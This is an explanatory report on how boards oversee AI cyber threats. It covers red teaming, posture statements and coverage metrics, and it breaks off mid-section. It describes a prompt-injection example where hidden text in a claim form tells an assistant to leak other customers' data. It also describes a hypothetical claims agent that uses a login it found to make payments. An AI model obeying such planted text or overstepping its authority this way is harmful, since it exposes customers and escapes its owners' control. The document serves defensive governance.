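# Reporting AI Threats to Boards and Acting on Red-Team Findings

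## What boards and AI red teams do

A board of directors oversees an organisation for its owners or members. It appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, and holds the executives to account. Those executives, known as management, run the organisation day to day and report to the board. A red team is a group of people, often using automated tools, who attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker finds them or an accident exposes them. AI has changed both the systems that organisations run and who can attack them. Many directors cannot yet judge either change from their own experience, and red-team results are some of the most direct evidence they can get.

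### Overseeing and managing

Directors traditionally follow the rule "noses in, fingers out", meaning that they can ask about anything but shouldn't do the executives' job for them. Drexel LeBow's *2026 Directors Dialogue Digest* (2026), a business school's briefing for directors, says the rule still holds but boards now need to follow events continuously, not only at quarterly reviews. AI strains the rule because directors and managers are learning the subject at the same time. Oversight usually works because the manager knows the subject and the director tests the reasoning. If neither knows it well, the director may mistake a confident presentation for knowledge.

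The Corporate Governance Institute, which trains directors, divides some typical AI work between management and the board. Management cleans data, chooses vendors and negotiates contracts, while the board helps to sign off major contracts and asks the large questions about them. In *Director Essentials*, a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the board also approves and scrutinises AI budgets. By the same logic, management hires the red team, picks the systems for it to attack and decides how to repair them. The board asks whether the testers reached the most important systems and whether the repair budget is large enough. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, summarises the board's role as to "oversee and challenge management".

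The division between board and executive decisions is hardest to maintain in an emergency. Executives normally decide whether to switch off a flawed system, but doing so may halt a service that thousands of customers depend on, and a fast attack may not leave time to call the directors together. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reported that participants at roundtables held by Australia's financial regulators in mid-2026 concluded that boards should settle such matters before a crisis, including who has the authority to escalate and which services to restore first.

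Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the auditors, and in many companies also cyber security. A risk committee, common in banks and insurers, compares the organisation's main risks with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said it is willing to take. Technology committees are rarer. Only 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have one, up from 15% in 2021, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*. PwC, a consulting firm, advises that the full board should usually keep AI strategy and divide other AI oversight among committees, because AI affects operations, staffing, financial reporting and compliance. This is sensible, but if a faulty customer chatbot raises separate questions for the audit and risk committees, each may assume the other is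 handling the problem.

The chief information security officer (CISO) and the chief risk officer (CRO) bring most of this material to the committees. The CISO runs the organisation's defences and usually commissions the tests of them, so they are often reporting on the quality of their own work. This is one reason to want a second view from the CRO or from internal auditors. The CRO keeps the overall picture of risk, including the risk register, which lists known risks with an owner, a rating and a planned response for each. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. When it wrote to them about AI, it addressed its detailed observations to the CRO, the CISO and the chief technology officer.

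Decisions about risk have little effect until they enter a funded plan. One name for such a plan is a "governance operating plan", but the term has no standard definition, and the official letters to boards in 2026 do not use it. Here it means a quarterly or annual plan that gives each risk action an owner, a budget, a deadline and a review date. For example, the plan might give the head of infrastructure £200,000 to replace the old claims server by 30 September, with a risk committee review in October. Management writes the plan, and the board approves the money and checks progress.

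### Red teams and the other kinds of test

Executives and vendors often use "tested" loosely, and the word can mean any of five different activities. A fictional insurer illustrates the differences. It has a website where customers file claims, and an AI assistant that reads the documents they upload and looks up their policies.

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known faults. The scanning program contacts each machine on a network, identifies its software and version, and checks them against a list of products with known flaws. At the insurer, it might report that the server behind the assistant lacks last month's security update. Scans are cheap and fast, but they mostly find common faults. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends scanning at least once a month but warns that scans can't match the depth of manual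 testing.

In a penetration test, a person tries to break into a chosen system with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares the test to a visit to the doctor that catches high blood pressure before it does harm. The insurer's tester might log in to the claims website as one customer, change a number in the web address and see another customer's file.

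Red teams test the whole organisation. Under the US government's definition, in the *red team* glossary entry of its standards agency, NIST, they emulate a potential adversary to show the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders, or "blue team". The European Central Bank built its scheme for testing financial firms on this idea. According to its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation, whereas a red-team test covers people, processes and technology together, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about it. The blue team is not told. The insurer's red team might pose as a car repair shop, trick a claims handler into giving up a password, and move from the handler's account to the payments system. The owners then learn how the intruders got in and how many days passed before anyone noticed.

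Such a test runs on live systems, so it can crash them or expose data. It is also expensive, and the ECB treats one every three years as the norm. It has no pass mark. EU law confusingly calls it a "threat-led penetration test", although by the ECB's own distinction it is a red-team test.

Red teaming of AI systems is newer and less settled. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. The field has no consensus on scope or on how to judge results, which has raised a worry that some of the work is for show. At the insurer, a tester might upload a claim form with a line of hidden text that tells the assistant to add other customers' details to its reply. Testers can also automate the work. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Systematic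 Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), one model writes attacks, the target responds, and another model judges whether the attack worked.

The people who test software and the people who test AI have worked largely separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. Testers did not exploit an AI component in any of the cyber papers. The AI papers all involved one, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues argue for merging the two fields, since attackers take whichever way in is easiest. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cyber security habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

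The case for merging seems stronger for the insurer, because its assistant runs on a server that somebody has to patch. The opponents have a better point about harms that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot that worsens a user's distress, and Sinha and colleagues themselves suggest bringing in psychologists for those. Repairs also differ, because developers can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the owner has to add layers of protection around the model and limit what it can reach.

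A model evaluation measures what an AI model can do under set conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the testers directed the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. No defenders were watching the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version of Mythos has since completed all the institute's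 attack simulations. The insurer's directors can learn from such evaluations what kind of attacker to expect, but not whether their own defences would hold.

In the safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys, AI developers commonly commit to evaluating a model's capabilities, then adding safeguards, then analysing the remaining risk, often with a red team's help.

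An audit is a check, by people independent of the work, on whether an organisation follows its own rules or an outside standard. The insurer's auditor might pick 40 security updates from the past year and count how many the staff installed within the 14 days that company policy allows. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes the NCSC's comparison of a penetration test to a financial audit, in which the finance team tracks the money daily and outsiders check that its processes are good enough. The comparison is a useful warning against leaving all the fault-finding to an annual test, but audits and red-team tests provide different evidence. An auditor can pass the insurer because staff met every deadline in the policy, even though a red team can break in through the AI assistant, which the policy doesn't cover.

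### Three kinds of AI threat

"AI threat" covers three situations that call for different defences.

Attackers may use AI, for example by having a model find a flaw in the insurer's website and write the code to exploit it. The insurer could face this even if it has no AI of its own. The attacker still gets in through an unpatched server or a stolen password, but needs less skill and time.

Outsiders may also attack the organisation's own AI systems. The hidden text in the claim form is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Other attacks include data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and tricking a model into revealing private data. The attackers may not need to use AI themselves.

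Finally, an AI system may exceed its authority with no attacker involved. This risk grows with AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Suppose the insurer tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent finds a login for the payments system and starts paying them. Sinha and colleagues liken this to an insider threat, with the software as the adversary. Writing in 2025, they judged that such systems seemed to pose very little risk, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. That judgement already looks outdated. Sibenco, a law firm, describes incidents from 2026 in which AI agents under test acted beyond their intended boundaries. Three of them, concerning Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, arose in the test environment of one outside testing firm, Irregular.

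Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these categories. When hidden text makes the insurer's assistant leak records, the assistant has exceeded its authority, but only because an outsider manipulated it. It makes sense to count that as an attack on the organisation's AI, and to keep the last category for behaviour that would have occurred without the outsider. If a criminal uses AI to write the hidden text, the case belongs in two categories, and the insurer needs both sets of defences. An employee who pastes customer files into an unapproved chatbot fits none of the categories, since nobody attacked and the chatbot did what the employee asked. It is still a leak, and the chatbot is another system that nobody has tested. An organisation can show that an agent exceeded its authority only if someone wrote down what the agent may do.

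AI developers categorise risks in different ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks of xAI and the South Korean company Naver separate misuse by people from loss of control over the AI, while Amazon's is organised by dangerous capability, such as offensive cyber operations.

### How the subject reached boards in 2026

The events of 2026 began on 7 April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would go only to selected organisations. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw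 in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview prompted the first of the letters to boards. On 15 April, in *AI cyber threats*, the UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the model was substantially more capable of cyber attack than any the institute had assessed before, and that such abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The Decoder reported that the institute had put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. It was then unclear whether the newest models marked a faster trend or a single jump.

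The ministers asked for ordinary measures. They asked boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting and regularly afterwards, and to rehearse their response to a serious incident. They asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, follow NCSC advice and join its free warning service. Kendall and Jarvis said the defences against AI-driven attacks are the same as those against traditional ones. That is reasonable for attackers who use AI, the only threat their letter covers, but these measures would do little to address the risks from the insurer's own assistant. The letter created no new legal duty, but Lewis Silkin, a law firm, argues that together with the NCSC's guidance it sets a benchmark for what a reasonably diligent director should know and do. No landmark case has yet tested this argument.

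Australia's regulators wrote soon afterwards, for somewhat different reasons. APRA's letter of 30 April grew out of a review of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, months before Mythos Preview appeared. The review found that AI adoption was outpacing the controls on it, and Mythos was an added concern. The speed of change in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, directly prompted ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) of 8 May. ("AFS licensees" are firms licensed to provide financial services in Australia.) ASIC named Claude Mythos as an example in its press release.

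In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned leaders that they expected AI to transform attack and defence within months, not years. On 5 August ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) published guidance for directors. AICD (2026) gave the regulators' warnings and the June statement as background. A US government order in June restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models may also have influenced the guidance, which includes advice on foreign control of AI vendors. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* pointed out that the advice came after the order, though ASD and AICD gave no particular reason for the advice.

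Anthropic has widened access. Since 6 October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, each of which includes a later Mythos model.

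## What "threat posture" means

The letters that ministers and regulators sent to boards in 2026 all asked, in one way or another, whether their organisations were ready. To answer, directors need to agree what "ready" covers. In this report, threat posture means how exposed an organisation is to a set of threats, and how ready it is to prevent, detect and recover from them, at a given date. Security staff more often talk about "security posture". *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, by New Zealand's NCSC, advised organisations to review their security posture after Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Security posture usually means an organisation's own defences, whereas threat posture also includes the attackers and so can change while the defences stay the same.

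### A dated statement in four parts

A posture statement has a date and covers who could attack or what could fail, what is exposed, how well the defences work, and how fast the organisation recovers. For the fictional insurer on 1 December 2026, it might contain the following:

- Criminals with AI tools could attack, and so could anyone who uploads a claim form with hidden instructions. The insurer's own claims agent could also make payments it has no authority to make.
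- Forty servers face the internet, and two suppliers can log in remotely.
- In October a red team reached the payments system in six days. Staff noticed on the ninth day. Nobody has tested the AI assistant.
- In a September rehearsal, staff took 52 hours to restore the claims service from backups. The target is 24.

Most of these entries record something that happened, whereas "the insurer has a strong patching policy" would record an intention. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes the same distinction in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a paper for security chiefs. It suggests asking what was the fastest security-driven change the company has made to a live system in the past year, and requesting "a real example, not a policy statement".

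If the board sees only the word "amber", it can't tell whether to pay for more testing, fewer exposed servers or better backups, because the four parts call for different spending.

The statement needs a date because it quickly becomes outdated. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Management should also rewrite the statement after a large change in the organisation's systems or in what attackers can do, even if the next quarterly review is weeks away.

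### Risk, maturity, compliance and inventories

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequence. If the insurer puts the chance of an attack that stops claims at 10% a year and the cost at £4 million, the expected loss is £400,000 a year. Posture provides much of the evidence for both numbers. The attackers, the exposed systems and the defences affect the likelihood, while the speed of recovery affects the cost. If faster recovery cut the cost to £2.5 million, the expected loss would fall to £250,000 a year. Two insurers with the same posture can still carry different risks if only one of them holds medical records.

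Security staff often write risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic point out in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that if any factor is zero, the product is zero. They wanted to rank attackers by how much concern they deserved, so they added their factors instead of multiplying them, to keep one missing factor from hiding the rest. Similarly, if a board's directors assume that nobody would bother to attack a small firm, every risk comes out near zero, however poor the defences are. A posture statement keeps the parts separate, so directors can still see the poor defences.

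A maturity score rates how well developed an organisation's processes are, often on a five-level scale. The insurer could score highly for patching because its staff document, measure and review the process, even though it takes two weeks. Compliance means the organisation met a set of rules when somebody checked.

An inventory of AI tools helps only with the part of the statement that covers what is exposed. It omits servers unrelated to AI and is often incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that staff outside IT are starting to use coding agents (AI agents that write and run code) to build software that central IT may not see.

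### Four hard cases

A haulage company that uses no AI can still be attacked by people who do. In an April letter quoted in Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, UK ministers expected attackers to target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector". Many attackers now use agentic offensive frameworks, programs first built for legitimate testing in which AI agents plan and carry out the steps of an attack. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 8,105 machines running them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC said the attackers were going after leaked or default passwords, badly configured infrastructure and weak points in the interfaces between programs. A haulage company's booking site could have all of these, so its posture statement has to list attackers with AI, even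 if the other three parts never mention AI. Someone should also check that the company's blank inventory of AI tools is accurate.

A company's posture can also worsen because a stranger released an attack tool. In July 2026 a user called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX, one of these frameworks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reported that intrusions surged in October and that Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by late November. If posture means only the state of a company's defences, the posture of the companies that ARTEX users attacked may not have changed in those months. A wider definition that includes the threat is more useful to a board deciding whether to bring forward a repair, because the board needs to know that more people can now exploit the fault.

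About three months passed between the release and the surge in that case, so "overnight" is an exaggeration. Boards may get more warning when a developer restricts its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Haigh cited the AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the frontier by four to six months. A board can use that time to fix the systems that would be worst affected.

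Several minor flaws can add up to a serious one. For example, the insurer's staff directory might be visible to anyone who knows its web address, the login page might allow unlimited password guesses, and one clerk's account might open a folder containing a server password. A tester might rate each flaw as low severity, but together they would let an outsider collect names, guess the clerk's password and use the server password to reach every customer file. A board report of "no high-severity flaws" would be accurate but badly misleading.

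The AI Security Institute described a real case of this kind, in which an ordinary user of a shared system could reach other users' data in five steps, without any action by the victims. An AI model found the route for under £150 in usage costs. The institute's engineers could follow it but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The statement's section on exposure should therefore describe routes to important systems as well as count flaws. Repairing any one step closes that route, so a cheap repair can be very valuable, though testers then need to look for a way round it.

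The last case is a company that holds a security certificate but has never faced a simulated attack. UK ministers say that the Cyber Essentials certificate significantly reduces the likelihood of a damaging incident. The NCSC calls it a starting point and not the end goal, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. From the certificate, the directors know that the company had certain protections in place when it was certified, but they don't know whether an intruder could get round them or how long staff would take to notice. The board should record how well the defences work as "mostly unknown", not as good or bad.

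### The two clocks

One of the most useful measures of posture compares two times, both counted from the discovery of a flaw. The first is the time until a working exploit exists, meaning a method or program that uses the flaw to break in. The second is the time until the organisation has installed the repair, or patch, on its last exposed machine. If the exploit comes first, the organisation is exposed for the difference between the two.

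AI has sped up the first clock. The Cloud Security Alliance told boards that AI had cut the time it takes a flaw to disrupt the business from weeks to hours. Its evidence includes the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker whose trend figure for 2026, apparently an average, was less than a day. A patch can also help attackers, because AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the vendor fixed. The NCSC has said that some activities "that once took weeks can now take minutes", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. It was referring to parts of an attack, such as finding flaws and scouting targets, not whole attacks.

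Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in the insurer's server software and releases a patch at the same time. The insurer's policy allows 14 days to install the patch. The figures in the table are invented, and all times are measured from the announcement.

| Situation | Exploit ready | Last server patched | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers | after 21 days | after 14 days | none |
| Attackers with AI | after 12 hours | after 14 days | 13.5 days |
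| Attackers with AI, faster patching | after 12 hours | after 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Attackers with AI, service taken offline after 4 hours | after 12 hours | after 24 hours | none, but 20 hours without service |
| Attackers found the flaw first | 30 days before | after 24 hours | 31 days |

In the first two rows, the insurer's staff do the same work and meet the same policy, so an auditor would pass them both times. In the fourth row, the insurer accepts an interruption to the business instead of exposure, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to reconsider how much of that downtime they'll tolerate. Patching faster does little in the last row, where the insurer would be exposed for a month even if it installed the patch within the hour. There it depends on noticing the intruder, keeping them from moving from one compromised machine to others, and restoring service. For this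 reason, the Alliance wants metrics to focus on the speed of recovery.

Average patching times can hide long delays. If staff patch 38 of 40 servers in two days and the other two in 14, the average is 2.6 days, but those two servers stay open to attack for 14 days.

The comparison has limits, since being exposed for 13.5 days doesn't mean that anyone will attack. Rushed patching is also risky, and some companies wait before installing updates in case an attacker has tampered with them. The Alliance concedes that this conflicts directly with its advice to patch faster. And many weaknesses have no patch, such as leaked passwords, which the owner has to cancel before an attacker finds them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quoted the NCSC's warning that attackers can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

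### How far AI has changed the threat

The Cloud Security Alliance makes the strongest claims. Its May paper called the change permanent and structural, and rated five risks as critical, including outdated risk models and staff who respond at human speed to much faster attacks. It cited Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two under the same conditions. The paper also reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to find 271 flaws, only three of which warranted an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That gap is a good reason not to judge danger by the number of flaws found.

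The Alliance noted in an appendix that the shorter time to exploitation had not yet produced a proportional increase in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents involved misused passwords, tricked employees or compromised suppliers. The paper is also partly a tool for winning budgets, and it supplies talking points for security chiefs. One is a promise that its recommended changes will return risk to "pre-Mythos levels", but the paper offers no measurement to support that.

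Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. About 69% of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks by developing tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, and those accounts had the highest risk scores on average. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

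That rise is suggestive, but the sample is not representative. Anthropic chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, and it can't see attackers who use other companies' models. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account's use of AI is, but doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed.

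They also found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a weak guide to risk. The most dangerous group in the data, which was behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software that let the AI carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

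In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested what newer models could do without human help on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The network had strong protections and no planted way in. The models started with a connection to it but no login, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

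Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team monitored it or responded to the intrusion. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services and none of the old, forgotten systems that real companies accumulate, though it is unclear whether that helped or hindered the models.

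Other conditions point the opposite way. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He said the tests did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

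### The dispute over novelty

The NCSC has long held that AI mostly improves old attack methods. In May 2025 it forecast that AI would strengthen existing techniques until 2027 "rather than creating novel threat vectors" (quoted in ITPro, *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It judged that the attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The frameworks were easy to detect because they were noisy, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. Microsoft agreed that ARTEX adds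 no new attack techniques.

In a second report, published on 25 November, the Cloud Security Alliance described the same tools as the "third wave" of AI-driven threats. It said that attackers had gained privileged access in under three hours in some cases, and that criminals with few resources could now run complex attacks. It accepted that such attacks had already been possible in theory. The two bodies therefore largely agree on the facts, but the NCSC emphasises that the methods are old, while the Alliance emphasises that many more people can use them at scale.

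The December tests complicate the NCSC's position somewhat, because the institute saw both Astra models do original security research, which it had not seen in earlier tests. Both can be right for now, since the NCSC judged real attacks, often run on cheap open models, while the institute tested the strongest models in a laboratory. If open models catch up during 2027, as Haigh expects, "not novel" may stop being true of real attacks too.

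In practice, the Alliance and the NCSC disagree about how soon to rely on AI in defence. Both recommend basics such as strong logins, fast patching and dividing networks into sections. The Alliance also wants security teams to adopt AI agents immediately, and to make their use compulsory. The NCSC expects AI-run defence to be the best answer eventually, but says it needs time to mature and puts the basics first. For the haulage company with a leaked password, the NCSC's order seems clearly right. A software company with a lot of its own code has more reason to follow the Alliance, because asking an agent to review that code is quick. It would still have to protect the agents, and the Alliance lists unmanaged agents among its critical risks.

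### What a general capability test can tell one company

The Zero Energy tests measured three AI models. The results bear directly on the first part of a company's posture statement, who could attack, and help with the other three parts only by comparison. The insurer's directors can learn from them that an attack of this difficulty needs neither a skilled human nor much money once the attacker has a model without safeguards.

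The directors can also go through the test conditions and ask which ones hold at the insurer. If nobody watches its alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning, the lack of defenders in the simulation is no reason to discount the result, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is short enough to finish several times in one weekend. A company that relies on cloud services differs more from the simulated network, so it should draw weaker conclusions about whether it is vulnerable or safe.

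Results also depend on the test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in finding new flaws in real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier. A board that saw only one of the two evaluations might think the model was unstoppable or that it still fell well short of the best human attackers, depending on which one it saw.

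The institute's £150 search, by contrast, tested one system and found a route that its owner could close. To learn the same about its claims website, the insurer would have to let somebody attack the site.

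## What red-team coverage shows and what it leaves unknown

Suppose the insurer does let a red team attack its claims website, and then some of its other systems. Each attack provides evidence about one system under one kind of pressure. The directors also need to know how much the testers left alone, because real attackers won't keep to the test plan. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, infer from current practice that the main aim of AI red teaming is a comprehensive view of all the harm a system could do, which people in the field often call coverage. No red team gets that far, so a board needs coverage as a fraction:

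coverage = relevant combinations tested ÷ all relevant combinations

A combination is one system paired with one type of attack, such as the claims assistant paired with hidden instructions in an uploaded document. It is relevant if an attacker could plausibly try that attack on that system and cause harm if it worked. It counts as tested once a red team has seriously attempted the attack on the current version of the system and recorded what happened. Relevant combinations that haven't been tested are the coverage gaps.

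### The insurer's grid

The insurer has 12 AI systems and a list of 20 attack types, which makes 240 combinations. Its security staff rule out 60 as irrelevant, such as an attack hidden in a sound recording against a system that accepts only text. The red team tests 90 of the remaining 180. It breaches the system in 18 and fails in 72. These figures are invented.

| | Relevant | Tested | Breached | Held | Not tested | Coverage |
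|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays claims | 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 20% |
| Other 11 systems | 165 | 87 | 17 | 70 | 78 | 53% |
| All 12 systems | 180 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 90 | 50% |

Overall coverage is 50%, but the worst gap is in testing the agent that pays claims, which can send money out of the company. The red team has tried only 3 of that agent's 15 relevant combinations, and one of those attacks worked.

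One way to correct for this is to give important systems more weight. If each of the agent's combinations counts ten times as much as any other, the tested total is 87 + (3 × 10) = 117 and the relevant total is 165 + (15 × 10) = 315. Coverage is then 117 ÷ 315, or 37%. The weight of ten is a judgement. A weight of three gives 46%, and a weight of 100 gives 23%. The insurer should choose the weight before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the one that makes coverage look better. Giving the agent its own row, as in the table, is simpler and needs no weights.

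### Where the denominator comes from

The denominator of a coverage figure depends on a list of systems, a list of attack types and a decision about which attack types are relevant to which systems. Mistakes in any of these can make coverage look higher than it is.

The coverage figure includes only systems in the inventory. If the marketing department has built an agent that the inventory omits, and 15 of the attack types could do harm through it, true coverage is 90 ÷ 195, or 46%, but the insurer will still report 50%. A company with an incomplete inventory therefore gets a higher score than one that has looked hard for its AI tools.

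Red teams often start from a public catalogue of attack types. One of the best known is ATLAS, from MITRE, the US non-profit that also maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI-enabled systems, with measures that reduce the risk. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. MITRE also began to grade techniques by the evidence for them. "Feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A red team short of time can use the grades to decide what to try first.

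Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in the phase that ended in April 2026, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. New entries lower the coverage percentage even if the testers have done nothing wrong. If the insurer's list grew from 20 attack types to 25, adding 45 relevant combinations, coverage would drop from 50% to 40% before any of the new combinations were tested. A coverage figure therefore needs the name and version of the list beside it, or the board may blame the red team for an update.

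The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a much shorter list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. The other seven entries include supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and misinformation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) links the entries to ATLAS and to its own top ten for AI agents.

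The OWASP list helps people set priorities, but it is a poor denominator for measuring coverage. Its entries are risks, not methods of attack, and one of them, misinformation, can arise from a model's own errors with no attacker involved. The list is also so short that a company could try one attack under each heading and report that it had covered the whole OWASP Top 10. ATT&CK is much longer, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October 2026 version, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Tests that covered the whole OWASP list in this way would cover only a small fraction of ATT&CK.

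Expert rankings of the top LLM risks can differ from incident records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if the ranking used only the number of recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That explanation is plausible but hard to check, and it suggests that an insurer shouldn't set its weights from incident counts alone.

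Deciding which combinations are relevant leaves the most room for self-deception. The insurer's staff may wrongly exclude data poisoning for the claims assistant because the insurer doesn't train the model. The vendor does train it, and someone could also tamper with the documents the assistant consults. Staff may also be tempted to exclude combinations that are merely hard to test, perhaps because a vendor's contract forbids it. If they marked 30 untested combinations as irrelevant for that reason, coverage would rise from 50% to 60% without any new tests. The insurer should therefore record the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who made it.

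Coverage also depends on who writes the list of harms to test. Critics of current practice say that in-house red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might name, and that the popular catalogues are too general for a particular setting. Kennedy and colleagues helped run public exercises in response. One enrolled 457 US residents, who tried among other things to make a meal-planning system give harmful food advice. Another, in Singapore, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. An insurer that works only from a security catalogue might never check whether its chatbot gives worse advice in Polish than in English.

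### Breached, held and not tested

Each relevant combination is in one of three states, and a summary can mislead by merging two of them. All of the following statements about the insurer are true:

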